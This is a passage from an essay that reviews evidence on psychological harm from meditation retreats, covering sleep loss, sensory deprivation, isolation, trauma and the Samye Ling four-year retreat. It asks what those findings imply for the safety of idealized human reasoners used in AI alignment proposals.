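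The researchers were not trying to measure rare harm. A registry entry that seems to describe the same project, *The influence of mindfulness meditation retreat on attention to internal experience*, sets out a plan to study attention in 90 retreatants and 45 controls. That sample is a sensible size for detecting changes that happen to many people, but too small to reliably detect a moderate increase in harm. If 5% of the controls deteriorated over the period and the retreat doubled this to 10%, a comparison of 89 people with 46 would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference.

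### How retreats could help most people and badly harm a few

A retreat can help most people and seriously harm a few, and an average can hide that harm. Suppose 1,000 people go on a retreat, and 990 of them gain 3 points on a 100-point scale of well-being while the other ten lose 50 points. The average is still a gain of about 2.5 points. A study that measured only the average would report a benefit, which is accurate for nearly everyone, but it would miss the ten people who got much worse.

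Counting the people who got worse is a better way to look for harm, but it can also mislead. For example, 10 in every 100 controls might deteriorate over a few weeks because of ordinary troubles at work or at home. A retreat might prevent half of these deteriorations but make one other person in every 100 psychotic. Only six in every 100 retreatants would then get worse, even though the retreat had caused a psychosis. To detect that harm, researchers have to count severe cases separately from mild ones.

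These numbers are invented, but something similar is probably true of real retreats. The controlled study makes it likely that short retreats leave most people feeling somewhat better, and that much of the sadness and anxiety people report during them would have happened anyway. It has almost no bearing on whether retreats occasionally cause psychosis. The best evidence for that is still the small number of people whose symptoms came back when they resumed intensive practice, together with the many whose first episode began within days of arriving. These cases make it more likely than not that retreats sometimes trigger such episodes. For a short retreat, a rate of several per cent seems unlikely, but anything from about one in 100 to one in several thousand would fit the findings so far.

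### A study that could measure rare harm

Researchers would need to enrol people before they leave for the retreat, then find out what happened to all of them, including those who went home early. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a protocol published in 2026, describes a plan to follow regular meditators in this way, because memory and self-selection distort retrospective surveys. A study of retreats would have to do the same at many centres.

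The study would also need a fair comparison. When a course has more applicants than places, the centre could assign places by lottery and offer the other applicants a place a year later. Both groups would then consist of people who wanted to go, and only chance would decide who went first. The researchers would define a severe episode in advance, for instance as a psychiatric admission, a new antipsychotic prescription or a suicide attempt. They would look for these episodes in medical records and ask relatives about them, because a person with paranoid delusions may not report a psychosis on a questionnaire. A year of follow-up would show which problems last.

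The main obstacle is the number of people the study would need. If one applicant in 1,000 would have a severe episode during three months at home, and going on a retreat tripled that risk, the study would need roughly 8,000 to 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Researchers in a country with good national health records could get an answer more cheaply by linking retreat centres' attendance lists to psychiatric admissions. They would study only retreatants who had been admitted at some point. If retreats cause breakdowns, these people should be admitted more often in the weeks just after a retreat than at other times in their lives. Each person would serve as their own control, so lasting differences between retreatants and other people would not affect the result. However, someone who has just left a psychiatric ward is unlikely to book a retreat,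 so there would be unusually few admissions in the months before one. The researchers would therefore have to compare the weeks after a retreat mainly with later periods.

Changes in values would be much easier to study than psychosis, because they are probably far more common. A lottery for retreat places with a few hundred applicants might be enough. Researchers could ask the winners and losers to make the same choices between career, family and practice before the retreat, on its last day and a year later. The losers would attend their own retreat only after the final set of choices.

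## Which parts of a retreat are responsible?

Even an exact count of the breakdowns that retreats cause would not show which part of a retreat causes them. Within about a day of arriving, a person on a Goenka course starts meditating for more than ten hours a day, stops talking, sits still, sleeps less, eats less and follows a teacher's instructions. An idealized reasoner might share only a few of these conditions, so it matters a lot which ones cause the breakdowns.

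### What meditators and teachers blame

Lindahl and colleagues asked their practitioners and experts what had influenced the difficulties they described, and sorted the answers into 26 factors. The average person named about 15. These are the ones that bear most on retreats:

| Factor | Practitioners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the teacher | 97% | 97% |
| Worldview or explanatory framework | 97% | 85% |
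| Amount, intensity or consistency of practice | 93% | 94% |
| Personality or temperament | 70% | 88% |
| Surroundings | 70% | 55% |
| Diet | 46% | 24% |
| Psychiatric history | 43% | 88% |
| Trauma history | 38% | 54% |
| Sleep | 38% | 18% |

The percentages count mentions of a factor as helpful as well as harmful, so they show what people thought was important, not what caused the trouble. People named teachers as a cause of trouble when the teachers were absent or unhelpful, but also as a remedy. Some experts recommended steady practice as a way through difficulties they expected to pass.

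Experts were twice as likely as practitioners to mention psychiatric history and half as likely to mention sleep. The two groups were mostly describing different people, which may fully explain the difference. But a teacher who sees a student for a few minutes a day may not know how the student is sleeping. Teachers also have some reason to attribute problems to the student rather than the retreat, and practitioners may have the opposite bias.

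Some meditators in the study put their strange ideas down to "retreat mind", the odd state that people expect to get into on retreat. Solomonova and colleagues suggest that this state might arise because retreats take away most of a person's usual sights, sounds, company and routine, cut sleep and change mealtimes. Meditation then reduces the input further by narrowing attention to one object. Sensory deprivation can produce hallucinations without any meditation, so the setting might account for much of what happens. Interviews cannot test this because everyone on a retreat experiences all these conditions together, but experiments can test some of them separately.

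### Silence and stillness

When little reaches the senses, the brain's expectations may take over, and a person can mistake their own imagery for something outside. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* explains that darkness, silence, isolation and stillness each remove a different kind of input. Monotony can have a similar effect, because people stop noticing a signal that never changes. Someone who sits in a meditation hall with closed eyes and follows their breath for hours gets very little sensory variety, even though the hall is not completely dark or silent.

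In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (2014), Daniel, Lovatt and Mason had 36 people sit for 25 minutes in a dark, silent chamber and spend another 25 minutes alone in an office. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations, and half had scored low. In the less prone group, the average score for perceptual distortions was 1.2 in ordinary life, 2.1 in the office and 4.9 in the chamber. In the prone group, it was 3.3, 5.8 and 10.8. Fifteen people had clear unusual experiences in the chamber, such as hearing music, seeing faces or animals, or feeling that they had left their body.

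Paranoia and delusional thinking did not rise significantly. People generally understood that their own minds were producing the experiences, which stopped soon after they came out. So 25 minutes of deprivation is enough to make healthy people perceive things that aren't there, apparently without causing delusions. Ten days might have different effects. Daniel and colleagues think longer deprivation could produce lasting symptoms, but an experiment this short cannot show whether it does.

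Expectation is a problem in this research. In an experiment from the 1960s, people given a panic button reported many more disturbances than people without one, presumably because the button suggested that something alarming might happen. Daniel and colleagues replaced the button with a microphone, but the participants who sat in the office first still reported more anxiety and more odd experiences throughout. They may have been guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Suggestion is probably not the whole explanation. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, a follow-up, found that suggestible people were no more affected than others once it took other traits into account, and that proneness to hallucinations was the best predictor.

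An idealized reasoner does not have to live like someone on a retreat. The person in Christiano's 2012 proposal has a computer and can run experiments, and designers could add a garden or a city. They might be tempted to leave these out because a bare room is easier to specify, but this risk looks fairly easy to avoid.

### Isolation

Other people often notice that someone's idea is strange before that person does. Someone who cannot talk for ten days loses this check, and may also start to imagine what the silent people around them are thinking. Solomonova and colleagues point out that the most common delusions involve other people, such as the belief that others are plotting against the person, sending them secret messages or lacking their special abilities. They also cite research linking hallucinations and psychotic symptoms to solitary confinement and to isolation during the COVID-19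 pandemic.

Research on solitary confinement and isolation during the pandemic is a poor guide to retreats. Prisoners don't choose solitary confinement, and some are already ill when it starts. The pandemic was frightening for reasons other than isolation. Retreatants choose to be silent, and they usually share a hall and a dining room with dozens of people. In the Varieties study, about three quarters of practitioners were working with a teacher when their difficulties began, and almost as many were practising within a community.

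The case report *Meditation* describes a woman in India who practised without guidance and spent most of her time in one room, away from her family, before she became psychotic. Being alone may have contributed, but withdrawing from other people is also a common early sign of psychosis, so it is hard to know which came first. She also had a family history of psychosis, in her mother and an uncle.

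The evidence is weak, but for anyone designing an idealized reasoner, isolation deserves more attention than silence because isolation is harder to remove. The person in the 2012 proposal is alone unless someone also models other people. In HCH, the person's only company is copies of themselves.

### Short nights

Sleep loss has the best experimental support as a cause of paranoia and hallucinations. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2017) asked 68 healthy volunteers, mostly students, to sleep only four hours a night for three nights in one week and as they liked in another, in random order. Wrist sensors showed that they slept an average of 5 hours 15 minutes a night in the short week and 6 hours 58 minutes in the other.

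After the short nights, average paranoia scores rose from 2.3 to 3.8, hallucination scores rose from 0.4 to 1.2, and thinking became more disorganized. Paranoia scores fell slightly in the normal week. Reeve and colleagues describe the changes after short nights as subclinical. Paranoia and hallucinations increased more in people who had higher scores to begin with.

Tiredness seems to lead to odd experiences mainly by worsening mood. The volunteers became more anxious, depressed and worried, and these changes accounted statistically for the rise in odd experiences. Their working memory also got worse, but that did not account for the rise. In another test, they drew coloured beads from a hidden jar until they were sure which of two jars it was. Tired people drew about as many beads as rested ones, so they had become more suspicious without becoming hastier, at least on this task.

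Two earlier experiments gave less consistent results. Keeping 25 people awake for 56 hours increased paranoia, but keeping 24 students awake for one night did not, though it did distort their perception. The review *Sleep and schizophrenia* describes this kind of experiment as strong evidence that lost sleep contributes to paranoia and hallucinations. That seems right for hallucinations and likely for paranoia.

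Whether sleep loss explains breakdowns on retreats depends on how much people sleep there. The Goenka timetable leaves six and a half hours between lights out and the wake-up bell. A student who slept through all of it would be closer to the normal week in this experiment than to the week of short sleep. But practitioners in the Varieties study often reported insomnia or a feeling that they needed less sleep, and one of Walsh and Roche's patients slept for two hours a night at most. Poor sleep can also be an early symptom of mania or psychosis, so a sleepless retreatant may already be getting ill.

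Sleep loss also poorly explains some of what retreatants come to believe. Many of the delusion-like ideas in the interviews were about having special knowledge or a special mission, but grandiosity did not change in the experiment by Reeve and colleagues. Three nights of short sleep therefore probably wouldn't make a student think they had to save humanity, though they might make the student afraid of the others in the hall.

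A good model of a human brain would get tired, so an idealized reasoner built on one would need sleep too. But designers could let them sleep comfortably for as long as they needed, or start every session from a well-rested state.

### Food

Evidence about food comes almost entirely from case reports. Joshi and colleagues list fasting, lost sleep and sensory deprivation as possible triggers of psychosis during meditation. In the case reports, retreatants who ate very little usually slept very little too, and nobody has separated the two effects. More practitioners in the Varieties study mentioned diet than sleep, but 38% had changes in appetite or weight, often a loss of appetite, so some may have eaten less because they were already unwell.

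Hunger could plausibly make a tired, anxious person worse. It seems unlikely to derange many people by itself, since a great many people fast for religious reasons every year without becoming deluded. It is also the easiest problem to solve for a simulated person, who can eat as much as they want.

### Hours of practice

If meditation itself is dangerous, more of it should usually be worse. Almost everyone in the Varieties study mentioned the amount or intensity of practice, but Lindahl and colleagues did not show that harm rises with dose. They checked their cases against 11 of the 13 criteria that regulators use to judge whether a treatment caused a side effect, and left the other two, a link between dose and harm and a known biological mechanism, for later work.

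The comparison by Solomonova and colleagues does little to show which parts of a retreat are responsible. Among practitioners with delusion-like ideas, 29 of 33 linked the start of their difficulties to a retreat, either alone or together with daily practice, compared with 28 of 35 among those without. This difference could easily be chance. Experience did not protect people. Of those with delusion-like ideas, 14 had practised regularly for more than ten years before their first difficulties, compared with seven of those without.

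Effort may matter as well as hours of meditation. Practitioners described agitation and other destabilizing changes during periods of intense striving. The man who decided that his retreat was a "set-up" had happily completed three identical courses before he tried much harder on the fourth, which had the same number of hours.

An idealized reasoner would have far more time than any retreatant. If long hours of inward attention are the main cause of harm on retreats, and if hard thinking counts as inward attention, the reasoner could be in more danger.

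### Teachers, doctrine and expectation

A teacher can make a crisis worse by telling a frightened student to continue, as happened on the emptiness retreat, but can also stop one. The man with bipolar disorder roared at a nun who had come to fetch him for walking meditation, and later began laughing hysterically. A monk told him "this is not Zen" and walked him to his car. The centre said he could come back when he was stable and had a note from a psychiatrist.

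Solomonova and colleagues describe another Tibetan Buddhist practitioner, who felt that a teacher had entered her and was showing her how to perform a ritual. Tibetan texts treat some such encounters as real attainments, so she could easily have found support for her belief. Her living teacher judged that the inner teacher was potentially dangerous and that her practice needed correcting, and she came to agree.

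About 70% of practitioners were working with a teacher, whether or not they had delusion-like ideas. Teachers may still matter, because a yes-or-no question about having one does not distinguish the monk at the Zen centre from the teacher on the emptiness retreat.

Doctrine clearly affects what people's delusions are about. Nine of the 33 had ideas about death or dying, while fewer than 1% of psychotic patients have the delusion that they are dead. These figures are only loosely comparable, because most of the nine did not have exactly that delusion. But Buddhist retreats do ask people to contemplate their own mortality. A doctrine that promises extraordinary insight to those who persist might also help explain the grandiose ideas that lost sleep and sensory deprivation do not seem to produce.

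It is less clear that doctrine or expectation can start an episode. Solomonova and colleagues compare retreats with pilgrimages, particularly cases of Jerusalem syndrome, in which visitors to the city develop religious delusions. Some of these visitors were probably becoming ill before they left home. Others had no known psychiatric history, fell ill over several days and tended to recover within a few more. If a sacred place and high expectations can do this to people who aren't meditating ten hours a day, they might also do it to people on a retreat. But travellers are often also tired and far from their friends, which could help explain the episodes.

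An idealized reasoner would have no guru, but would probably know that an AI was going to act on their conclusions. On a retreat, the belief that the future of humanity depends on you is a warning sign. For the idealized reasoner it might be roughly true, which would make it much harder for anyone to notice when the belief had become exaggerated.

### Who is vulnerable?

The evidence conflicts on teachers' frequent claim that the people who break down were already fragile. Ten of 33 practitioners with delusion-like ideas had a psychiatric history, as did 10 of 35 without such ideas. Solomonova and colleagues conclude that an earlier illness cannot be the simple explanation, and it can't explain the delusion-like ideas of the 23 practitioners who had no psychiatric history.

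The comparison is much weaker evidence that psychiatric history makes no difference. The groups are so small that the true gap could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. The researchers had also excluded anyone whose earlier illness could explain all of their symptoms. Finally, everyone in both groups had run into difficulties with meditation, so the groups could still have looked the same even if a psychiatric history doubled the risk of every kind of difficulty.

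There is more evidence linking trauma to adverse effects. *Childhood trauma and subclinical PTSD symptoms predict adverse effects and worse outcomes* (Canby, Cosby and colleagues, 2025) reports on 104 people with depression or strong negative moods who took eight-week mindfulness programmes that included 45 minutes of home practice a day. Among the 77 with full data, 11 had a bad effect that lasted more than a day and interfered with their lives. Each extra point on a 0-to-4 scale of childhood emotional abuse multiplied the odds of such an effect by 2.9. Having some symptoms of post-traumatic stress, short of the full disorder, multiplied them by 4.8. With only 11 cases, these figures are very imprecise, and the true value of the second could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 19.

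One woman with a history of sexual abuse had to stop an exercise that focused attention on her hands because it made her feel trapped. A retreat that spends days on bodily sensations could plausibly be worse, although nobody in this trial was on a long retreat. All three programmes in the trial involved meditation, so we also can't tell how many bad weeks the same people would have had without meditating. In an earlier trial that Canby and colleagues reanalysed, people with more childhood trauma had worse depression outcomes whether they took the course or stayed on the waiting list. In other trials, mindfulness therapy was especially good at preventing relapse in people with childhood trauma who were not currently depressed.

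The preprint *Mental Health Symptoms Do Not Increase Risk for Distressing Experiences* seems to contradict the idea of vulnerability altogether. It compared 89 people on six-day retreats with 44 matched controls, apparently in the same project as the controlled study by Hadash and colleagues. People who started with less depression and anxiety had a larger excess of distressing experiences on retreat compared with daily life. Two weeks later, people with high anxiety and those with low anxiety both rated the effects of these experiences as more positive than negative.

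The study measured what the retreat added, which may make this result less surprising. Suppose anxious people have four distressing experiences a week both at home and on retreat, while calm people have one at home and three on retreat. The retreat would then add two for calm people and none for anxious people, even though the anxious people still had more. The result is good news for people with ordinary anxiety who are considering a short retreat, but it doesn't apply to someone with a history of psychosis.

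The evidence therefore conflicts partly because it concerns different risks. Ordinary anxiety and low mood may not make a short retreat much more distressing. Childhood trauma probably makes lasting problems more likely, at least in people who are already depressed. For psychosis, the best evidence is indirect. Walsh and Roche's three patients all had schizophrenia, and in the experiments on sleep loss and sensory deprivation, the people most prone to odd experiences reacted most strongly. A family history of psychosis may matter too, and asking only about a person's own past would miss it.

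Designers could choose someone with a calm temperament and no history of illness. This would probably help, but it would not guarantee this person's safety, because most of the people with delusion-like ideas would have passed the same check.

### Retreats compared with holidays

A direct way to separate the effects of meditation from those of its setting is to send two groups to the same place and have only one meditate. *Physiological Effects of Psychological Interventions Among Persons with Financial Stress*, a review, describes such a trial, in which Creswell and colleagues randomly assigned 35 stressed, unemployed adults to three days of either mindfulness training or relaxation at a retreat centre. The 18 meditators had a larger fall in interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation linked to stress, and larger increases in the connections between two brain networks. According to the review,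 the researchers did not report whether participants felt less stressed, less anxious or in a better mood.

*Enhanced Attentional Network by Short-Term Intensive Meditation* compared two groups at a Buddhist temple in Korea. One did 19 hours of mindfulness training over four days, while the other relaxed and kept a diary, with the same food and group size. *The Immediate and Sustained Positive Effects of Meditation on Resilience* reports a similar four-day comparison of 30 meditators with 17 people on a relaxation retreat. Both groups scored higher on mindfulness and resilience at the end, but only the meditators kept the gains for three months. So a few quiet days away may explain much of the immediate benefit of a retreat, while meditation makes it last.

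*The health impact of residential retreats* summarises another trial, in which 94 healthy women stayed at a Californian resort. Sixty-three spent five days on meditation and yoga, and the other 31 had a holiday. The researchers followed the women for ten months and measured gene expression, among other things.

Blasche, deBloom and colleagues (2021), in *Is a meditation retreat the better vacation?*, instead compared people in different settings. They studied 59 members of a Buddhist organization who went on retreats, 37 who meditated a little on holiday and 24 who went on holiday and did not meditate. The retreatants averaged 34 hours of meditation a week, ten times as much as the people who meditated on holiday. They felt less relaxed and less in control of their time than either holiday group, but felt they had learned more. Ten days after coming home, the three groups were equally tired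 and happy. After ten weeks, both meditating groups were doing better than the people who had not meditated, but the retreatants were doing no better than those who had meditated on holiday.

This result seems to count against the idea that more hours always bring more benefit, but it is not a clean test. People chose their own group, and only 129 of the 452 who had agreed to take part answered all three questionnaires. Those who dropped out looked similar at the start, but someone who had a terrible retreat might well have ignored an email about it ten weeks later.

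These studies cannot show which part of a retreat causes rare, severe harm. The researchers measured inflammation, brain connections, tiredness and well-being, not psychosis. About 170 people meditated on retreat in the four studies whose sizes are clear, far too few to detect harm that affects one retreatant in 1,000. The design can also hide a cause that both groups share. If isolation or a strange bed caused the harm, the people relaxing would suffer as much as the meditators, and the comparison would show no difference.

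Harm may also need several causes at once. Lindahl and colleagues think that meditation can cause difficulties by itself, but that other factors affect how likely and how severe they are. Researchers could test this with four groups at the same centre. Two would meditate and two would read quietly, and one group of each kind would sleep eight hours a night while the other slept five. If meditation is dangerous mainly for tired people, paranoia should rise most in the group that meditates and sleeps five hours. The volunteers would need careful screening, and the study would measure only mild symptoms, which may not have the same causes as psychosis. Two more groups could spend the same hours in silence working on a hard question in ethics, which would be much closer to what an idealized reasoner has to do.

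## Is meditating enough like deliberating for the comparison to hold?

Until somebody runs that experiment on silent ethical thinking, the case for comparing retreatants with deliberators depends on how much meditation and deliberation have in common, and in some respects they are close to opposites.

### Letting thoughts go and following them up

A mathematician who suspects a mistake in a proof checks it line by line, whereas a meditator with the same suspicion tries to notice the thought and return to the breath. After enough of this, thoughts may stop coming. In the Varieties study by Lindahl and colleagues, 37% of practitioners reported periods with few or no thoughts.

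Many meditators also want to change the self that does the thinking. Researchers call some techniques, including Vipassana, "deconstructive". According to *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, these techniques aim to dissolve the belief that the self and other objects of consciousness exist independently. If someone practises this for weeks and then no longer feels that their thoughts are their own, the training has arguably worked. Deliberation doesn't have this aim, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from it just because it is also prolonged.

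Deane and colleagues' theory would strengthen this objection. On their account, a deliberator who pursues a thought and makes progress teaches the brain the opposite of what a meditator teaches it by watching urges fade. But if Ciaunica and colleagues are right to blame self-monitoring, a person who keeps examining their own motives could also be at risk.

Deliberators can also write things down, which Goenka students agree not to do. Someone with a written argument can find the step that fails, compare it with what they thought last month, or show it to a friend. Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking*, asked 96 students to spend 15 minutes a day for three days on their worst experience, either writing about it, talking into a tape recorder or thinking privately. Four weeks later, the students who had written or talked were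 more satisfied with their lives than those who had only thought. When 111 students did the same with their happiest experience, those who thought privately did better. Writing therefore changes how thinking affects people, though not always for the better. These experiments measured well-being, not whether anyone reached a sounder conclusion.

### Meditation that uses thinking

Some meditators use directed thought, in analytical meditation and koan practice. If these practices harmed people, it would be harder to say that deliberation carries no such risk.

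But analytical meditation is an unusual sort of reasoning. In *Comparative EEG analysis of Sutra and Tantra meditations*, many practitioners said after their sessions that they had alternated between analysis and concentration, using analysis to sharpen or regain their focus. Practitioners also know roughly where the analysis should lead: to a deeper understanding of Buddhist ideas such as emptiness and impermanence. This makes it closer to working through a textbook proof than to finding out whether a theorem is true. A student who concluded that there is a permanent self would presumably have to redo the analysis. Self-inquiry, a practice from the Hindu tradition of Advaita, also has an expected result. *Who am I?* explains that practitioners investigate the "I" in order to dissolve it.

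There are also very few cases involving directed thought. When their difficulties began, only one of the 60 practitioners in the Varieties study was mainly doing analytical meditation, and three were mainly doing koan practice, compared with 20 each for concentration and insight practice. These counts don't show that directed thought is safer, because only two of the 60 had ever made analytical meditation one of their two main practices, and only six had done so with koans. We can't turn the counts into risks without knowing how many hours people spent on each technique. Even the woman who became psychotic after a retreat on emptiness is an unclear case, because she had stopped having thoughts for about three days.

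For *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences*, Palmer, Kadri and colleagues (2024) asked 613 meditators how much they used each of 50 techniques, and how often they had psychotic-like experiences in daily life, such as feeling that something on television was meant especially for them. Only 16 people scored above the clinical cutoff. People who made more use of techniques aimed at an empty state of mind had more of these experiences, while those who made more use of techniques focused on the breath had slightly fewer.

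This seems to support the objection, since a deliberator is not trying to empty their mind. But Palmer and colleagues measured the "emptying" group with five techniques: singing mantras, humming, visualizing a deity and merging with it, opening oneself to blessings, and contemplating a spiritually important question such as "Who am I?" None of these is sitting with a blank mind, and the last involves thinking. Contemplating such a question had a correlation of 0.23 with psychotic-like experiences, one of the highest for any technique. Reading the same passages of a text over and over, which was not in the "emptying" group, had a correlation of 0.22. Watching thoughts arise without holding on to them had a correlation of −0.10. So meditators who contemplated a question like "Who am I?" tended to report more psychotic-like experiences than other meditators, while those who let their thoughts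 go reported, if anything, slightly fewer.

A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who already have strange experiences may also be drawn to asking who they are. Those who meditated for spiritual reasons had more such experiences too, even after the analysis controlled for technique. Days spent on retreat made no detectable difference. The survey therefore does not show that contemplating a question is dangerous, but it is some evidence against the view that directed thought is what protects deliberators.

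An earlier survey, *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, found that 30% of people who used only deconstructive techniques had had a particularly unpleasant experience, compared with 20% of people who used only other techniques. It does not help much here, because it grouped koan practice and self-inquiry with Vipassana and "just sitting".

A better reply to the objection is that people on silent retreats think a great deal, whether or not they mean to. A quarter of the practitioners in the Varieties study described their thinking as sped up, which they usually found unpleasant. Two had obsessive, repetitive thoughts about whether they were behaving ethically, a problem Lindahl and colleagues heard about mainly from people in monasteries. A meditation manual describes what people are trying to do, which may be quite different from what they actually do during hours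 of practice.

### Four years at Samye Ling

The closest case to prolonged solitary thinking is a four-year Tibetan Buddhist retreat at Samye Ling, a centre in the south of Scotland, which 26 men and 20 women entered in the spring of 1989. Their ages ranged from 23 to the sixties. Some had never been on a retreat, while at least one had spent more than seven years on retreat.

*Self-Awareness of Participants in a Long-Term Tibetan Buddhist Retreat* (Page, Weiss and colleagues, 1997) describes a retreat where the day ran from 4:00 am to 11:00 pm. Retreatants could communicate with the outside world by letter once a week in the first year, once a month in the second, once every six months in the third, and not at all in the fourth. Kelsey's report for The Independent, *Buddhist monks seek solace in a retreat from the modern world*, adds that they spent most of their time meditating in small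 wooden boxes, where they also slept. The retreat master told them that the Berlin Wall had come down.

In the third year, the participants spent six months in silence, confined to their rooms. They did not change their clothes and washed only their faces and teeth. MacLachlan, McAuliffe and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Four Years of Participation in a Tibetan Buddhist Retreat*, place this period in the second year and say the centre discouraged writing as well as talking. Afterwards, 23 people filled in a two-page form for the researchers, with space for a diary of the day, reflections on the past six months and aims for the next six.

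Nine women and two men wrote about being happy or satisfied. One woman called it "the happiest time of my life" and said that being alone and not talking had taught her to find happiness in herself. Another said the six months had "easily been the best of my life".

Most accounts of struggle came from men. One found the two middle months "dark and lonely" and noticed himself "getting paranoid", though not very depressed. He thought living like this was a bit like being mad, but ended up feeling happier and more honest with himself. Another described a tension that could appear as fear, paranoia, nervousness or even elation. He suspected it came from always feeling he was under-achieving.

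A third man felt that he was "stewing in the juice" of his own past misdeeds. His memories were so intense that he wanted to turn them off like a television, but he could not. He was "forced to analyze every situation in detail" to find out what he had done wrong. He decided that anger, pride, greed and dishonesty had led him to make a mess of many situations, and he resolved never to let it happen again.

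This man was deliberating about how to live. He went through particular cases, looked for what they had in common, reached a conclusion about his character and formed a new aim. He doesn't seem to have chosen to do this, and he couldn't stop. Another man compared the silence to "intensive psycho-analysis", with memories from all phases of his life streaming past. So the objection that retreatants don't think about what deliberators think about is wrong for at least some of them.

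### How much the Samye Ling accounts can prove

Page and colleagues conclude that the six months did not appear to harm how the retreatants saw themselves. That is a fair reading of most of the forms, but the conclusion leaves out half of the people who started.

Accounts differ on how many people had left. Page and colleagues write that 23 people, 12 women and 11 men, remained in the retreat at this point. But MacLachlan and colleagues studied the same retreat and report that 35 people finished it, including 18 men, and Kelsey also counted 35 coming out. Unless a dozen people left and came back, 23 must be the number who answered the researchers. So 11 of the 46 dropped out, or about 24%, and at least 12 others stayed but did not fill in the form.

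None of these reports explains why the 11 left. The only clue comes from The Herald's *Advancing into blissful retreat*, about a later retreat at the same centre. Of the 45 people who entered that one, 33 finished, one died of a brain tumour, and 11 left because of their own health, their relatives' health or "other problems". One woman went home to Germany to look after her parents, then returned for the end. Some of the people who left either retreat may have been having breakdowns, or none may have been. If all 11 who left the first retreat had broken down, the breakdown rate would have been 24%. The true figure is probably much lower, but we can't tell from these sources how much lower.

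MacLachlan and colleagues tried to measure health and stress with questionnaires every year. Thirty-four people volunteered, but only six, all women, answered every time. Their average score for symptoms of poor health fell from 10.8 on the first test to 2.8 on the last, but the first scores varied so widely that the fall was not statistically significant. MacLachlan and colleagues take the lack of significant change as evidence that the retreat did no harm, but they acknowledge that only a large change would have shown up in six people. Many retreatants may have stopped answering simply because they thought filling in questionnaires broke their silence.

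The written accounts have other weaknesses. The form had a general request for reflections but no specific questions about fear, strange beliefs or trouble functioning. The retreatants wrote just after the silence ended, when some were glad to be talking again. They also still had more than a year to go, which gave them a good reason to believe they were doing something worthwhile. Page and colleagues filed the remark about paranoia under a theme called "Struggle Leading to Insight". The man who made it thought his struggle had been worth it, but a heading like this makes it difficult to count any struggle as mere harm.

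Even the paranoia is hard to attribute to thinking, because lack of sleep or food could also have caused it. *The Impact of External Phenomena on Participants in a Long-Term Buddhist Retreat* (Page, Weiss and colleagues, 1999) reports that the retreatants had at most five hours for sleep, usually ate salad and a piece of bread for lunch, and sometimes fasted.

At least 23 people lived through six months of near-total isolation and still wrote coherently about it on their forms afterwards, with sensible and often modest plans. One hoped to relax more while meditating, and another wrote "I would quite like to be alive" in six months' time. They had chosen this life, and the retreat had cut back their outside contact gradually, so a person who went straight from an office into six months of silence might do much worse.

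### Reflection and rumination

The man with the intense memories could have been reflecting or ruminating. *Relationship between rumination, self-compassion, and psychological health among Japanese university students* explains that psychologists distinguish the two by what drives them. Rumination is negative, repetitive thinking about oneself that starts from a sense of threat, loss or injustice, whereas reflection is attention to oneself out of curiosity. Someone who keeps asking "Why do I always ruin things?" is ruminating, while someone who wonders why they were rude to a colleague on Tuesday may be reflecting.

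Reflection is usually the healthier of the two, but in some people it is linked to more symptoms of depression. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* (Brennan, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2015) studied 274 people with a history of at least three episodes of depression. It measured how much they reflected, how mindful they were, and how well they could recall specific events from their lives instead of vague generalities. In most of the group, people who reflected more had fewer symptoms. But among people who were low in both mindfulness and memory for specific events, those who reflected more had more symptoms.

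The study took all its measurements at one time, so depression may have caused the vaguer memories and gloomier reflection rather than resulted from them. Its participants were also far more vulnerable than a typical deliberator. Still, it is good evidence against treating all thinking about oneself as equally risky. It also suggests a reason the man at Samye Ling came through his ordeal fairly well, since he was analysing particular situations and had practised mindfulness for at least two years. Brooding dropped after six-day retreats, so meditation may even protect people from rumination.

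When someone deliberates about their values, reflection can turn into rumination. A person may start out curious about whether they treat animals well enough and conclude that they have been doing something terrible for thirty years. That conclusion is a threat and a loss, and from then on they may be thinking about it because they can't leave it alone.

### Which deliberators resemble retreatants?

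An engineer working out whether a dam will hold and a person asking what they should care about are both deliberating, but they resemble someone on a meditation retreat in very different ways.

| | Retreatant | Person solving an outside problem | Person examining their own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of thought | Breath, body and mind, plus unplanned memories | Something other than themselves | What they care about, and whether they should |
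| External feedback | Little, mostly from a teacher | Often plenty: calculations fail, models break | Little: people can object, but no test settles it |
| Company | Often other people, but usually in silence | Usually colleagues who can check the work | Optional, and easy to avoid |
| Duration | Days to years, for most of the day | Hours to years, with breaks | Usually short spells, but with no natural end |
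| Freedom to stop | Free to leave, though often after promising to stay | Can put the problem aside or give it up | Can stop discussing it, but may not be able to stop caring |

The engineer differs from the retreatant in nearly every row of the table, and feedback is probably the most important difference. An engineer who becomes grandiose about a design will eventually find that the calculations don't support it. Retreats provide almost no evidence about how such a person would fare, even over many years.

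The person examining their values has much more in common with the retreatant. Both are thinking about themselves, and neither can easily tell when they have made a mistake. Checking a new value against their other beliefs is of limited help, because a determined enough person can make their beliefs consistent by giving up the ones that conflict with it.

How much deliberation resembles a retreat in company and duration depends on how the person does it. Someone who discusses their values with friends over dinner once a week is hardly like a retreatant. A person who deliberates alone for years is more like one, and may also have to wait years to find out whether it is safe. The Center for Contemplative Research, which runs long solitary retreats, says that people sometimes discover hidden psychological problems only years into a retreat, and it keeps psychologists available for them. This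 is one organization's account of its own retreatants and doesn't measure how often such problems occur, but it is a reason not to take a good first month as proof that the rest will go well.

A person is free to stop only if they are both allowed to and able to. The abbot at Samye Ling told The Herald that the centre would never prevent anyone from leaving, but permission to leave did not help a man who could not shut off his memories. *Attentional Disengagement Deficits Predict Brooding, but Not Reflection, Over a One-Year Period* found that people who had trouble turning their attention away were more prone to brooding over the following year, but not to reflection. A deliberator's inability to drop the question and enjoy a meal may therefore be a better warning sign than the number of hours they have spent on it.

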